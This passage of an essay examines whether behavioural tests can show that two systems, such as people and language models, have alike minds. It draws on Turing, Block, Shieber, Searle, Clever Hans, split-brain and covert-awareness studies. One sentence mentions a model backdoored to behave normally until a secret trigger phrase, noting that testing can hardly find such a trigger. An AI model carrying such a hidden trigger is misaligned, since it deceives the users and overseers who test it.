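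Maguire and colleagues read Turing's whole paper as concerned with the limits of finite testing, though they do not discuss the sixteen-figure program. They think he held that we can never decide from finite behaviour whether a system is intelligent, but that a good test can make us very confident. For example, it is possible but very unlikely that someone you talked to for an hour on a video call was a recording. They compare a good test to an exam that is hard to pass without mastering the subject.

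Maguire and colleagues think Turing probably knew that finitely many questions cannot determine what a black box computes, because the proof resembles one he published in 1936. This is speculative, and he does not state the result in his 1950 paper. It would not have undermined the imitation game, since one can estimate how often interrogators are wrong from a finite number of games. It matters when someone infers from those games that the machine would match a person on questions no interrogator asked.

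The sixteen-figure program illustrates a different task, recovering a rule from its results, which can be hopeless even when comparing two machines is easy. Anyone could tell Turing's program from a person by asking for one reply, since no person could do the calculation in two seconds. Suppose instead that one of two sealed boxes contains the program. A tester gives both boxes the same 20 sixteen-figure numbers, chosen at random, and their replies agree every time. An unrelated program that gave random sixteen-figure replies would match all 20 about once in 10³²⁰ attempts. The tester still cannot predict the next reply, but has excellent evidence that the boxes follow the same rule on most numbers.

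This example supports the distinction that Maguire and colleagues draw between deciding and testing, whether or not Turing had it in mind. Agreement on answers that are hard to produce any other way is strong evidence that two systems behave alike, but it cannot rule out a box that follows Turing's program on every number except one.

### Differences that no practical test can find

A difference can escape every practical test even when it is present throughout the record. In the examples so far, it stayed hidden because the tester had not yet tried the right input. Turing noted that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine chooses at random, since a machine that takes its choices from the digits of π would have a similar effect. An observer who thought of π could check for it, but cryptographers have designed programs, called pseudorandom generators, that are meant to pass every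 check anyone could carry out.

A pseudorandom generator takes a short random string of binary digits, the seed, and computes a much longer string from it. Imagine a test that reads a string and outputs either 1 or 0. The definition compares how often it outputs 1 on strings from the generator and on strings from fair coin tosses:

|P(test outputs 1 on a generated string) − P(test outputs 1 on coin tosses)| ≤ ε

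The generator is pseudorandom if, for every efficient test, ε becomes negligible as the seed gets longer. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. ε is negligible if, for every fixed power of the seed's length, it eventually falls below one divided by that power.

Suppose a generator turns a seed of 128 bits into a string of a million bits. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A judge with unlimited time could distinguish its output from coin tosses by listing every string it can produce and checking whether a given string is on the list. This judge would almost never be wrong, because coin tosses would almost never produce a listed string. If the generator is secure, a judge with any realistic amount of computing power does no better than guessing. The string contains the information needed to tell the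 two sources apart, but no practical test can extract it.

Researchers commonly assume that such generators exist. This is equivalent to assuming that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way. A proof that one is would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Maguire and colleagues arrive at the same unsolved problem when they ask whether truly hard exams exist.

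A short program and a series of coin tosses work in completely different ways, so even finding no difference on every practical test would not show that two systems work by the same process. But hiding a difference this well takes careful design, and nothing suggests that an ordinary language model's imitation of people does so. The Finnish judges who misread slang did not face such a well-hidden difference.

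### What a tester has to assume about a mind

A finite test can establish full behavioural equivalence only if the tester knows something about the systems beyond their answers. A limit on their number of states would be enough, and the brain may well have one. Turing reports estimates of the brain's storage capacity from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits and favours the lower values. Even 10¹⁰ digits allow 2 to the power of ten billion states. Moore's limit on test length for two such machines is finite but far too large to be useful, since an eighty-year life lasts only about 2.5 billion seconds.

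Turing accepted that the nervous system is not a finite-state machine, since a small error in the size of a nerve impulse can have large effects, but he argued that an interrogator could not exploit the difference. A digital computer could imitate a slightly inaccurate continuous calculating machine, for example by answering a question about π with 3.13, 3.14 or 3.15 in suitable proportions. If he was right, the finite model is adequate for conversation, but its size remains a problem. Another problem is that Chow's method returns the machine to its starting state before every sequence, and a person cannot be reset in this way because they remember the previous question.

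Language models suit the theory better, because a model without stored memories starts afresh with each new conversation, and the text it is processing serves as its state. Models read text in word pieces, often from a vocabulary of around 100,000. With that vocabulary, a model that can take in 100,000 pieces at once has about 10 to the power of 500,000 possible states. Turing estimated about 10 to the power of 50,000 for the Manchester computer. A tester can therefore calculate a limit for a language model, but it is too large to use in practice.

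Models also usually generate words partly at random, while Chow's method assumes that the same inputs always give the same outputs. Kocsis and colleagues extend it to some machines that can move from one state to any of several others. But if the outputs are random, the tester has to repeat each question and accept a margin of error, as in any statistical comparison.

Vaandrager and Melse propose assuming that every state lies close to a familiar one. This is more realistic for a system that nobody built to conceal anything. Even then, there are ten billion ways to continue any opening by two word pieces. The assumption fails for a model trained to behave normally until it reads a secret phrase. Such a model works like a combination lock, and a phrase of five word pieces has about 10²⁵ possibilities.

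A tester who accepts a weaker conclusion need not assume any limit on the number of states. Suppose each system always gives the same answer to a given question, and the tester draws questions at random from a definite collection, such as all the enquiries a library received last year. If the systems agree on all N questions drawn, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on less than about 3/N of the collection. For three thousand questions, that is about one in a thousand.

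This method works for both people and language models, but it assumes that neither system behaves differently because it is being tested, and that future questions will resemble the collection. The remaining disagreements could all concern the same rare kind of question, and if next year's readers ask that kind more often, the figure of one in a thousand will no longer hold.

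## If two systems behaved alike on every possible test, would their minds be alike?

No one can run every possible test, but philosophers have asked what would follow if a person and a machine behaved alike on all of them. Most of the debate is about whether the machine would have a mind at all, even one that works very differently from ours.

### The benefit of the doubt

Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, applies Turing's "polite convention" about other people to robots, much as Chen and colleagues apply it to language models. He argues that if we credit other people with minds only because they behave as we do, we have no grounds for refusing the same benefit of the doubt to a robot whose behaviour we can't tell from a person's.

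In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad (2001) asks for much more than a five-minute game. A machine reaches his level T2 if it could be someone's pen-pal for life without arousing suspicion. At T3 it must also do everything people do with their bodies, such as recognising and handling objects. T4 requires the internal workings to match too, and T5 requires a match in every respect science can measure. Harnad considers the extra demands of T4 and T5 arbitrary. He challenges anyone who claims a better way of detecting minds to say what it is, and thinks every proposal turns out to be either arbitrary or another test of what the system can do.

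Matching total performance, as Harnad demands, is also better evidence about process than matching only part of it. He points out that there are always more ways to produce a fragment of an ability than the whole. A chess program can work in ways that would be useless for conversation, so fewer designs are possible for a system that plays chess, converses and cooks. A broad match in behaviour may still leave several designs possible.

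The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1985 that even a short conversation can be enough to test for thinking, because hardly anything could pass the Turing test without a much wider ability than it directly tests. If a stranger claims to know Helsinki well, for example, you might ask for directions between a few pairs of streets that you choose. Correct answers are good evidence that the stranger could give thousands more. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, quotes Dennett's view that the test is "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". This defence assumes that judges may ask about anything and use that freedom well.

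### Where functionalists and behaviourists disagree

Harnad allows that a robot could pass T3 and have no mind. Behaviourists rule this out, because they hold that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. On their view, two systems that are fully equivalent in behaviour have equivalent minds by definition.

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), recounts a well-known objection to behaviourism by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. They argued that a desire cannot be defined by behaviour alone, because what it leads someone to do depends on their other beliefs and desires. For example, wanting an ice cream cannot simply be a disposition to take one when it is offered, because people who want one will not take it if they think it is a tube of axle grease, or if they would rather not owe anyone a favour.

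Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, which consists of the inputs and other mental states that bring it about and the outputs and further mental states it leads to. Pain, for example, typically results from injury and produces wincing and a desire for relief. They hold that anything with the right organisation can have such states, whatever it is made of.

Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, remarks that functionalism and behaviourism "need not be far apart in spirit". The simplest functionalist theory identifies mental states with the states of an abstract computing machine, defined by a table of inputs and outputs. But even this theory can distinguish systems that behaviourists cannot. For example, two boxes might both show 0 whenever someone presses a button, though one has a single internal state and the other alternates between two. No behavioural test could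 separate them, yet they are organised differently. A functionalist can therefore accept that two systems behave alike on every possible test and still deny that their minds are alike.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Block argues that no behavioural capacity is enough for intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason. He first strengthens the view he wants to refute by removing its reliance on human judges, who are too easily fooled for their verdicts to define intelligence. The program Eliza mostly picked out keywords such as "father" and gave stock replies, but the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block instead considers the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

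This claim survives the usual objections to behaviourism. A good actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something without intelligence could pretend perfectly to have it. Block's answer is a machine that works as follows:

1. Programmers list every series of sentences that people could type in an hour and keep those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly.
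2. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The judge replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one and types the next sentence, and so on.

The programmers might give the machine a personality, such as Block's Aunt Bertha's. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. The machine is like Ben with his memorised multiplications, on a much larger scale. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had described a similar machine in 1956, in a passage that Shieber quotes. They noted that a machine with a suitable dictionary of responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without fitting our ordinary idea of thinking.

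Block also imagines a robot of this kind, whose eyes might send it a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such series are possible in a given time, so the programmers could in principle list a sensible action for each one. The robot would then pass Harnad's T3 as well as T2.

The intelligence behind Aunt Bertha's replies belongs to the machine's programmers, so one might take the example to show only that behaviour can mislead a judge about where the intelligence is. Block anticipates this objection and replies that a machine with the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as elementary. He admits that he cannot say exactly what richer kind of processing intelligence requires.

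Block does not require intelligent beings to think as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, until psychologists discover that their minds work by very different mechanisms from ours. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this that they are not intelligent. On his view, two beings that behave exactly alike may have minds that work differently, or only one of them may have a mind.

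### How large the table would be

A conversation of 1,500 characters is about 300 words long and fits on one page. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, made up of 26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks, the number of possible strings is:

30¹⁵⁰⁰ = 10^(1500 × log₁₀ 30) ≈ 10²²¹⁶

Most possible strings of text are gibberish, so a table of only the sensible conversations would be smaller. Block assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. He also describes a smaller machine, arranged as a branching tree, that stores just one reply to each thing the judge might say, so only the judge's half of the conversation adds to the count.

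Another way to exclude gibberish is to use Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, since much of it is predictable. By that estimate, there are about 2¹⁵⁰⁰ ordinary English texts of 1,500 characters.

| What is counted | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| All strings of 1,500 characters | 10²²¹⁶ |
| Sensible conversations of an hour, by Block's estimate | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
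| The judge's half of such an hour | 10⁷⁵⁰ |
| Ordinary English texts of 1,500 characters | 10⁴⁵² |
| The judge's half of such a text | 10²²⁶ |
| Atoms in the observable universe | 10⁸⁰ |

Even the smallest of these tables would have to store about 10¹⁴⁶ replies on every atom.

Block replies that the size doesn't matter. He is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a single counterexample refutes a definition even if nobody could ever build it. This is a good reply to a definition. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people can also treat success in a behavioural test as evidence of a mind without claiming that it logically guarantees one. If we want evidence about a real machine, we can ignore designs that could not exist.

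### What a long enough test can rule out

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing the Turing test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that the test can show, with a tiny chance of error, that a machine is not using a lookup table like Block's.

His model is the interactive proof, a method from computer science in which someone becomes convinced of a claim by asking random questions. Suppose Peter says that two large networks of points and lines have different structures. Victoria secretly picks one at random, shuffles its points, shows Peter the result and asks which network she picked. Peter can work out the answer if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

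Shieber uses similar reasoning to get from a sample of conversations to a general capacity. Suppose the judge draws k conversational challenges at random from all the possible ones. The machine replies sensibly to more than 75 per cent of them. If it could do so for fewer than half of all possible challenges, the probability of such a good result would be:

P(misleading result) < e^(−k/16)

This is about one in 500 for 100 challenges and one in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The judge can therefore be almost certain that the machine would cope with at least half of the challenges that nobody set.

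A table would need an entry for each of those untested challenges, and physics limits how many entries there can be. Shieber cites an estimate that the observable universe can store at most about 10¹²⁰ bits. By Shannon's estimate, that is roughly the number of possible English texts of 400 characters, so no table could cover everything a judge might type in about 80 words. Shieber also gives a more cautious limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits, which the judge would exceed with about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. The table for Block's robot would reach the lower limit with a single picture of 20 by 20 black or white dots, which has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible forms, or about 10¹²⁰.

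The weak point is the assumption that the judge picks at random from all possible challenges. Real judges tend to ask similar things, and Block suggests that a machine with a modest table and some of Eliza's tricks might do as well as most people. A judge can make this much harder by drawing 28 words at random from a list of 20,000 and asking for a story that uses them in that order. There are about 10¹²⁰ such requests, so with a longer list, no machine could store stories for even a small fraction of the possible requests.

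The judge also has to make sure the machine is working alone. Shieber describes a six-line program that takes part in two Turing tests at once and passes each judge's messages to the other. Both judges have an intelligent conversation, but the program contributes nothing to it. Reading a transcript is not enough either, since the judge may have asked only questions the programmers had prepared for. Shieber notes that such a demonstration can look very convincing to an onlooker.

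There are nearly 10⁴⁰ ways to choose two twenty-digit numbers, while the highest estimate of brain capacity that Turing reports is 10¹⁵ binary digits. Ben could not have memorised all the answers, so if he correctly multiplies pairs that his teacher picks at random, he must be calculating. But there are several methods of multiplying large numbers, and his correct answers do not show that he uses the same one as Anna.

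The same is true of language models. If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and stores each in 16 binary digits, it holds 1.6 × 10¹³ digits in total. That is fewer than the number of possible English texts of 44 characters. A model of this size that gives sensible replies to most requests longer than about nine words cannot store a separate reply for each. It must use regularities in language, but the calculation doesn't show whether people use the same ones.

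Shieber says that he has answered only Block's argument and that another argument might succeed. Block describes a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the movements of all the particles in their body. It solves the same equations over and over, so it needs no gigantic table, and Shieber's argument does not rule it out. In 1981 Block doubted that such a simulation would be intelligent, and he had the same doubt about simulations of the person's nerve cells or psychology. Shieber reports that Block later thought he had gone too far in doubting the intelligence of a simulated nervous system.

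### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment (1980) is directed at all computer programs, including those too small to contain a table like Block's. As Harnad describes it, the experiment starts with a program that can pass the Turing test in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, takes the computer's place and follows the program's rules by hand, recognising the symbols only by their shapes. People outside the room receive fluent replies, yet Searle doesn't understand a word. He does everything the computer did, so he concludes that the computer didn't understand Chinese by running the program either.

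According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the written records. The whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not, just as a person can understand English although no single nerve cell does. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

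Some defenders of the systems reply suggest that there would then be two minds in Searle's head. Harnad too quickly dismisses this as science fiction invented to save a theory. Searle can tell us in English that he doesn't understand the conversation, but if we ask in Chinese, the reply is that the speaker understands it very well. His answer in English settles the matter only if there cannot be any understanding in his head that he is unaware of, which is what his opponents deny.

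Intuitions about work on this scale are also hard to trust. A language model that uses all of its trillion parameters for each word piece needs about two trillion steps of arithmetic to produce one. A person doing one step a second would take more than 60,000 years. The philosopher Paul Churchland compares Searle to someone who waves a magnet, sees no light and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic. Harnad replies that the waved magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is too low for us to see, and that nothing suggests a similar threshold of speed or complexity at which following rules becomes thinking. The room's slowness is therefore a reason to distrust Searle's intuition, but not a reason to believe that the system understands.

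Harnad accepts Searle's argument against T2 but thinks a T3 robot escapes it. A program does the same thing whatever runs it, so Searle can take the place of any computer, but he cannot replace a robot's cameras and limbs just by following rules. Harnad thinks the cameras and limbs also give the robot's words their meaning. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese would go from one unknown word to another forever, so some words have to connect directly with things the learner has seen or handled.

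Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, concludes that GPT-4 does not understand what it writes, because it lacks this direct contact with the world. He admits that he was surprised by how well it performs, since in 1991 he had found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about the world for ever without having encountered anything in it. GPT-4 did not pass a lifelong test, but its abilities cast some doubt on that expectation. Harnad also wrote in 1991 that a pen-pal's letters alone might be enough to convince us of a mind, so his verdict on GPT-4 depends partly on knowing what kind of system it is. Like Block, he lets facts about a system's internal workings count against the evidence of its conversation.

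The philosopher Constant Bonard argues in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) that even if people need some knowledge of objects and events before they can learn a language, it doesn't follow that a model does. The model might acquire that knowledge from its training text. Bonard proposes to work out which mental abilities human communication requires, find experiments that test for them and run those experiments on the machine. Human-like results would be evidence that the machine has the abilities, even if nobody understands how it works.

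One such ability is understanding what people mean beyond what they literally say. Bonard told ChatGPT-3.5 that someone had asked whether Joe brought beer to a party and been told "He forgot his wallet". The model correctly inferred that Joe probably hadn't brought any. Bonard notes that this may have been luck, so he wants systematic experiments instead of impressions from conversation. Good results would be evidence that the model can interpret such remarks, but it might still do so by a different process from ours.

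### When a machine has learned the signs of feeling

Experience is harder to test than understanding. Harnad thinks any evidence we could collect about a system would fit equally well with its feeling something or nothing. He still thinks robots that pass his test probably can feel, though we can never be sure (Harnad, 2003, *Can a Machine Be Conscious?*).

How a machine came to behave like us may weaken this inference. We take an injured dog's whimpering as evidence of pain partly because nobody designed the dog to convince us. A language model learns from a huge amount of text in which people describe their feelings, so we would expect it to produce similar descriptions whether or not it feels anything. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews use the term "gaming problem" for the possibility that a system meets our criteria for feeling because it has learned those criteria from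 us.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a related argument by comparing such machines to mimics in nature. Harmless hoverflies evolved wasp-like stripes because birds avoid insects that look like wasps. Stripes are a fairly good sign that a wasp can sting, but they are no evidence that a mimic can. Similarly, if a machine shows outward signs of consciousness because its makers wanted it to resemble conscious people, those signs give us little reason to believe it is conscious.

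Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of animals that feel pain guard an injured leg, and 10 per cent of animals that don't feel pain also do. If we start out thinking an animal is 50 per cent likely to feel pain, seeing it guard its leg raises that probability to 90 per cent. Now suppose engineers train a robot to guard a damaged leg 90 per cent of the time, and the training would work equally well whether or not the robot felt pain. If we again start at 50 per cent, seeing the robot guard its leg leaves the probability unchanged.

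This removes a reason to believe that the robot feels pain, but gives no reason to believe that it does not. The calculation also assumes that a robot without feelings could learn the behaviour just as easily. Bonard points out that a model trained only to predict text might develop other goals or abilities because they help it predict. Feelings might develop in the same way, if having them were the easiest way to imitate someone who has them. Nobody has shown this, and Harnad thinks it is unclear why a system would need to feel anything to do what people do.

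Another reply is that people learn by imitation too. Children learn to say "that hurts" from adults, and we still take their complaints seriously. But babies cry before they can copy any words, so imitation seems to give children a name for something they already feel. Children also have the same kind of body and brain as the adults who taught them. A language model has no such body or brain, and it showed no signs of pain before it learned the words for it.

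This answer is also a problem for Harnad's argument. If a child's brain and early crying are part of our reason for believing that the child feels pain, then other people's behaviour is not our only reason for believing that they have minds. A robot could match that behaviour perfectly, and we would still lack some of the evidence about it that we have about each other. Harnad acknowledges that we become less confident that other animals have minds as they become less like us. As he would say, we cannot check whether any particular bodily likeness matters to feeling, but we cannot check this for any particular likeness in behaviour either.

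The gaming problem also affects evidence against feeling. If developers train a model to say that it has no feelings, we would expect it to say so whether or not it has any, so its denials are no more informative than the complaints of a model trained to sound hurt.

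## What have better tests revealed in people and animals?

The argument from better tests includes the historical claim that later tests have found differences earlier ones missed. In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason to expect this. He imagines looking at Rembrandt's *Lucretia* beside a superb copy. X-rays and chemical analysis have established which is which, but he can't see any difference. Goodman argues that he can't know he never will, because people learn to make distinctions they once couldn't. Knowing that the paintings differ gives him a reason to compare them closely, and each look is practice in telling them apart.

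Goodman's historical example is Han van Meegeren, who painted new pictures in what passed for Vermeer's style rather than copying existing ones. Leading experts accepted them until van Meegeren confessed in 1945. By the time Goodman wrote, even people with a modest knowledge of art were astonished that anyone had been fooled. Goodman argues that experts judge a newly found picture against those they already accept, so once they had accepted one false Vermeer, the next looked more convincing. After the confession, viewers could compare the real Vermeers with the van Meegerens as separate groups. Similar practice also helps people recognise text written by machines.

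Goodman starts from laboratory results that have already proved a physical difference between the original and the copy. His argument is a reason to keep looking, but it doesn't show that there is a visible difference to find. If the copy matched the original in every detail the eye can make out, no amount of practice would help a viewer tell them apart. Likewise, we know that a person and a language model are built differently, but that doesn't mean a judge will eventually notice the difference in their conversation.

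Psychology and medicine offer cases in which the subjects stayed the same and the test changed.

### A horse that answered arithmetic questions

In 1904 a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. He also appeared to read, tell the date and recognise musical notes. Hans answered strangers even when von Osten was away, which made a circus trick seem unlikely.

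That September, thirteen men, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager, Paul Busch, spent two sessions of more than four hours each looking for a trick. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) records that different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands, while Busch watched his behaviour as a whole. Nobody saw a signal. The group concluded that Hans was not being deliberately helped, and also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". They took no position on whether Hans could think, but Stumpf later complained that many people had read their statement as saying that Hans could.

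The group ran five trials in which someone gave Hans a number while von Osten was absent, and von Osten then had to set a sum using that number. Hans nearly always tapped the number again instead of doing the sum. The group had a possible excuse for him, because in two of the trials the man who gave him the number had mistakenly told him to repeat it.

Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, centred his investigation on this kind of trial. He showed Hans a card that nobody else could see, or had two people each whisper a number in the horse's ear so that neither knew the sum. He alternated these trials with others in which the questioner knew the answer, so that tiredness or unfamiliar conditions could not explain Hans's failures.

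| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pfungst then used large blinders to find out how the answers reached Hans. The horse was right in 6 per cent of the trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner and in 89 per cent of those in which he could. (Popular accounts often attach these figures to the wrong experiment. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, for instance, gives 6 per cent as the score when von Osten did not know the answer.)

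A poor version of the blinder test had suggested that Hans did not need to see. Von Osten had supplied smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not be sure whether Hans had peered round them. Hans was right in 72 per cent of these doubtful trials. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have found Hans right about half the time when he supposedly saw nothing.

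The cue turned out to be a slight change of posture. While Hans tapped, questioners waited tensely for the right number and moved a little when he reached it, without knowing it. Pfungst learned to make these movements on purpose and could then get any answer he liked without asking a question. The observers had relied on their own eyes to detect cues, and Hans could see smaller movements than they could. Stumpf admitted that he had not expected this, because he could not believe that a horse would see movements that Busch missed.

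Repeating the old trials would never have exposed Hans, just as asking Ben more questions from his memorised table would never have exposed him. The new trials separated two explanations that had always predicted the same taps. The Hans case also complicates Goodman's account of how people learn to see. Stumpf reports that spectators who had been told what to look for still left saying there was nothing in the movements. Pfungst, who could see them, had years of laboratory practice with very brief visual signals.

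### Patients with a divided brain

The corpus callosum is a bundle of fibres connecting the left and right halves of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to relieve severe epilepsy. It has over 200 million fibres, according to the neuroscientist Roger Sperry in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*. Yet in the early 1940s, A. J. Akelaitis and others described patients who seemed to manage without them, and extensive neurological and psychological testing had apparently found no consistent symptoms. According to *Interhemispheric relationships* (1969), these reports helped establish a general doctrine that any deficits came from other brain damage. To neurologists, this enormous, central structure therefore appeared to do nothing important.

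Cats and monkeys also looked ordinary after the operation. As *A little history goes a long way* describes, Sperry's group therefore designed tasks to isolate what the corpus callosum does. They also cut the crossing of the optic nerves, so that each eye sent information only to its own side of the brain. They trained an animal with one eye covered, then tested it with the other eye covered. Such studies consistently revealed functions that depended on the corpus callosum. Gazzaniga, Bogen and Sperry (1962), in *Some functional effects of sectioning the cerebral commissures in man*, contrasted these findings with the apparent lack of deficits in people. They had begun testing a 48-year-old war veteran after a complete section, and the early results tended to support the animal findings.

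Tests of this kind in people work because each half of the brain sees the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. Suppose a patient who speaks with the left hemisphere looks straight ahead while the word "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog". When asked to draw with the left hand what they saw, the patient draws a fire. An ordinary examination misses this because patients can move their eyes and use both hands, which gives both hemispheres the same information.

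Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, repeated such tests on three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. In one task, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger and the patient had to point to the spot. One woman was right in all 26 trials when she answered with the hand that had been touched. When she had to show the matching spot on her other hand, she was right in 4 of 30, no better than guessing. She also insisted that she felt nothing when an experimenter put an object in her left hand, although she could easily locate touches on that hand when she answered with it.

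A fourth patient still had about a centimetre of the corpus callosum. Bekir and colleagues expected him to transfer what he saw between hemispheres, but not what he felt. He showed no disconnection in any task, and used the opposite hand to locate touches correctly in all ten trials. This null result is more informative than those of the 1940s, because the same test had shown a clear deficit in other patients. Ten trials are still not many, since someone who succeeds three times in four would get all ten right in about one set of ten out of 18.

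The study is weaker where it treats a non-significant score as a failure. One of the fully sectioned patients named three of five objects held in his left hand, when guessing would have given him one. The p-value was 0.058, so Bekir and colleagues counted him as performing at chance. Five trials are too few to support that conclusion, although his touch results, 7 out of 8 with the same hand and 3 out of 8 across hands, fit the general pattern better.

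Researchers also disagree about how complete the separation is. An earlier report described fully sectioned patients who could respond with either hand to information shown to one hemisphere. Bekir and colleagues found nothing like this in their patients. They suggest that the earlier patients may have used cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up outward signs from the other, such as a small movement. If so, these signs helped the patients as his questioners' cues helped Hans, and a test that allows such signs will make separated hemispheres look connected.

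### Patients who do not respond

To judge whether a patient with severe brain damage is aware, doctors traditionally ask the patient to do something simple, such as move a hand. *Can she hear me?* points out that this uses movement as a proxy for awareness. A patient who understands the request but cannot move looks the same at the bedside as one who cannot understand it.

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues reported a way to tell them apart. They asked a woman diagnosed as vegetative, meaning awake but without signs of awareness, to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. A scanner recorded changes in her brain's blood flow, which resembled those of healthy volunteers doing the same. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* reports that the first large study using this approach detected such responses in about 10 per cent of vegetative patients.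 Other teams have found them with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp and can be done at the bedside.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from six centres in several countries. Of 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25 per cent) responded to commands on a scan, on EEG or on both. Some of these patients had shown other signs of consciousness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes. By the percentages in the study, about 28 of the 60 had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state, roughly one in five of all the patients with that diagnosis. *Can she hear me?* gives "up to 1 in 4" for vegetative patients, but that is the proportion for all 241 patients.

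The new tests also missed many people. Bodien and colleagues gave them to 112 patients who responded visibly at the bedside, nearly all by following commands, and detected a response in only 43 (38 per cent). Even among healthy volunteers, detection rates in small trials had ranged from 70 to 100 per cent. Imagining tennis for several minutes takes more memory and concentration than moving a hand once, and the researchers had set strict thresholds to avoid false alarms.

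A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is as likely as not to be able to. If the scan detects 38 per cent of those who can and never gives a false positive, a negative result lowers the probability only from 50 to about 38 per cent. The scan can miss patients who are able to follow commands, just as the bedside examination can.

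The 25 per cent figure is also uncertain. The proportion ranged from 2 to 45 per cent across centres, which recruited different kinds of patients and used different methods. Scans and EEG agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may have fluctuated between sessions, or that the methods measure different things. Either would make it hard to say exactly how many patients can follow commands, but the earlier assumption that none could is no longer reasonable.

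This advance required recording the brain directly, whereas Pfungst and Sperry's group had relied on behaviour such as taps, hand movements and spoken answers. Improving or repeating the bedside examination would not help with a patient who cannot move at all. Researchers could interpret the recordings because they already knew how a healthy human brain responds to the same instruction.

The result also separated two groups of patients whom doctors had classed together, and showed that one group had more in common with healthy people than anyone could see at the bedside.

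### When a better test removes a difference

Better tests can also show that an apparent difference never existed. Object permanence is the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus)* describes the stages in which psychologists test it. In a visible displacement task, the subject watches someone hide an object and has to find it. In an invisible displacement task, the object moves while it is out of sight, usually inside a container. Human infants pass this second task between 18 and 24 months of age.

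Dogs do well when they can see where an object goes, but they struggled with a harder task. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did not reliably look behind the screen. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, explain that early researchers concluded from this that dogs lacked object permanence. Later work suggested that the container distracted the dogs, so they followed it instead of the reward.

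A 2014 experiment by Corsin Müller and others, cited by Voudouris and colleagues, supports this explanation. Using a container made dogs worse even at visible displacement, which is an easier task. A dog that fails when a container is present may therefore not have lost track of the object. Studies using several other measures now suggest that dogs do have object permanence. The apparent difference between dogs and two-year-old children came at least partly from the equipment.

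Voudouris and colleagues see the same danger in tests of language models. A model may do badly at sums with long numbers partly because it processes digits in groups, so "100" can be a single symbol. Performance improves greatly when researchers reduce this problem. A test designed for one kind of mind can therefore suggest a false difference as easily as it can miss a real one.

Redesigning a task does not always change the result, however. *Horses Solve Visible but Not Invisible Displacement Tasks* describes an experiment in which horses found food after visible movements but not after invisible ones. The researchers then tested other horses on a version designed to be easier and less confusing, and the outcome was the same. They conclude only that their results do not support the view that horses understand invisible displacement. This caution is appropriate, because horses might do better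 on a further redesign, as dogs did on later tasks.

### Which stories people retell

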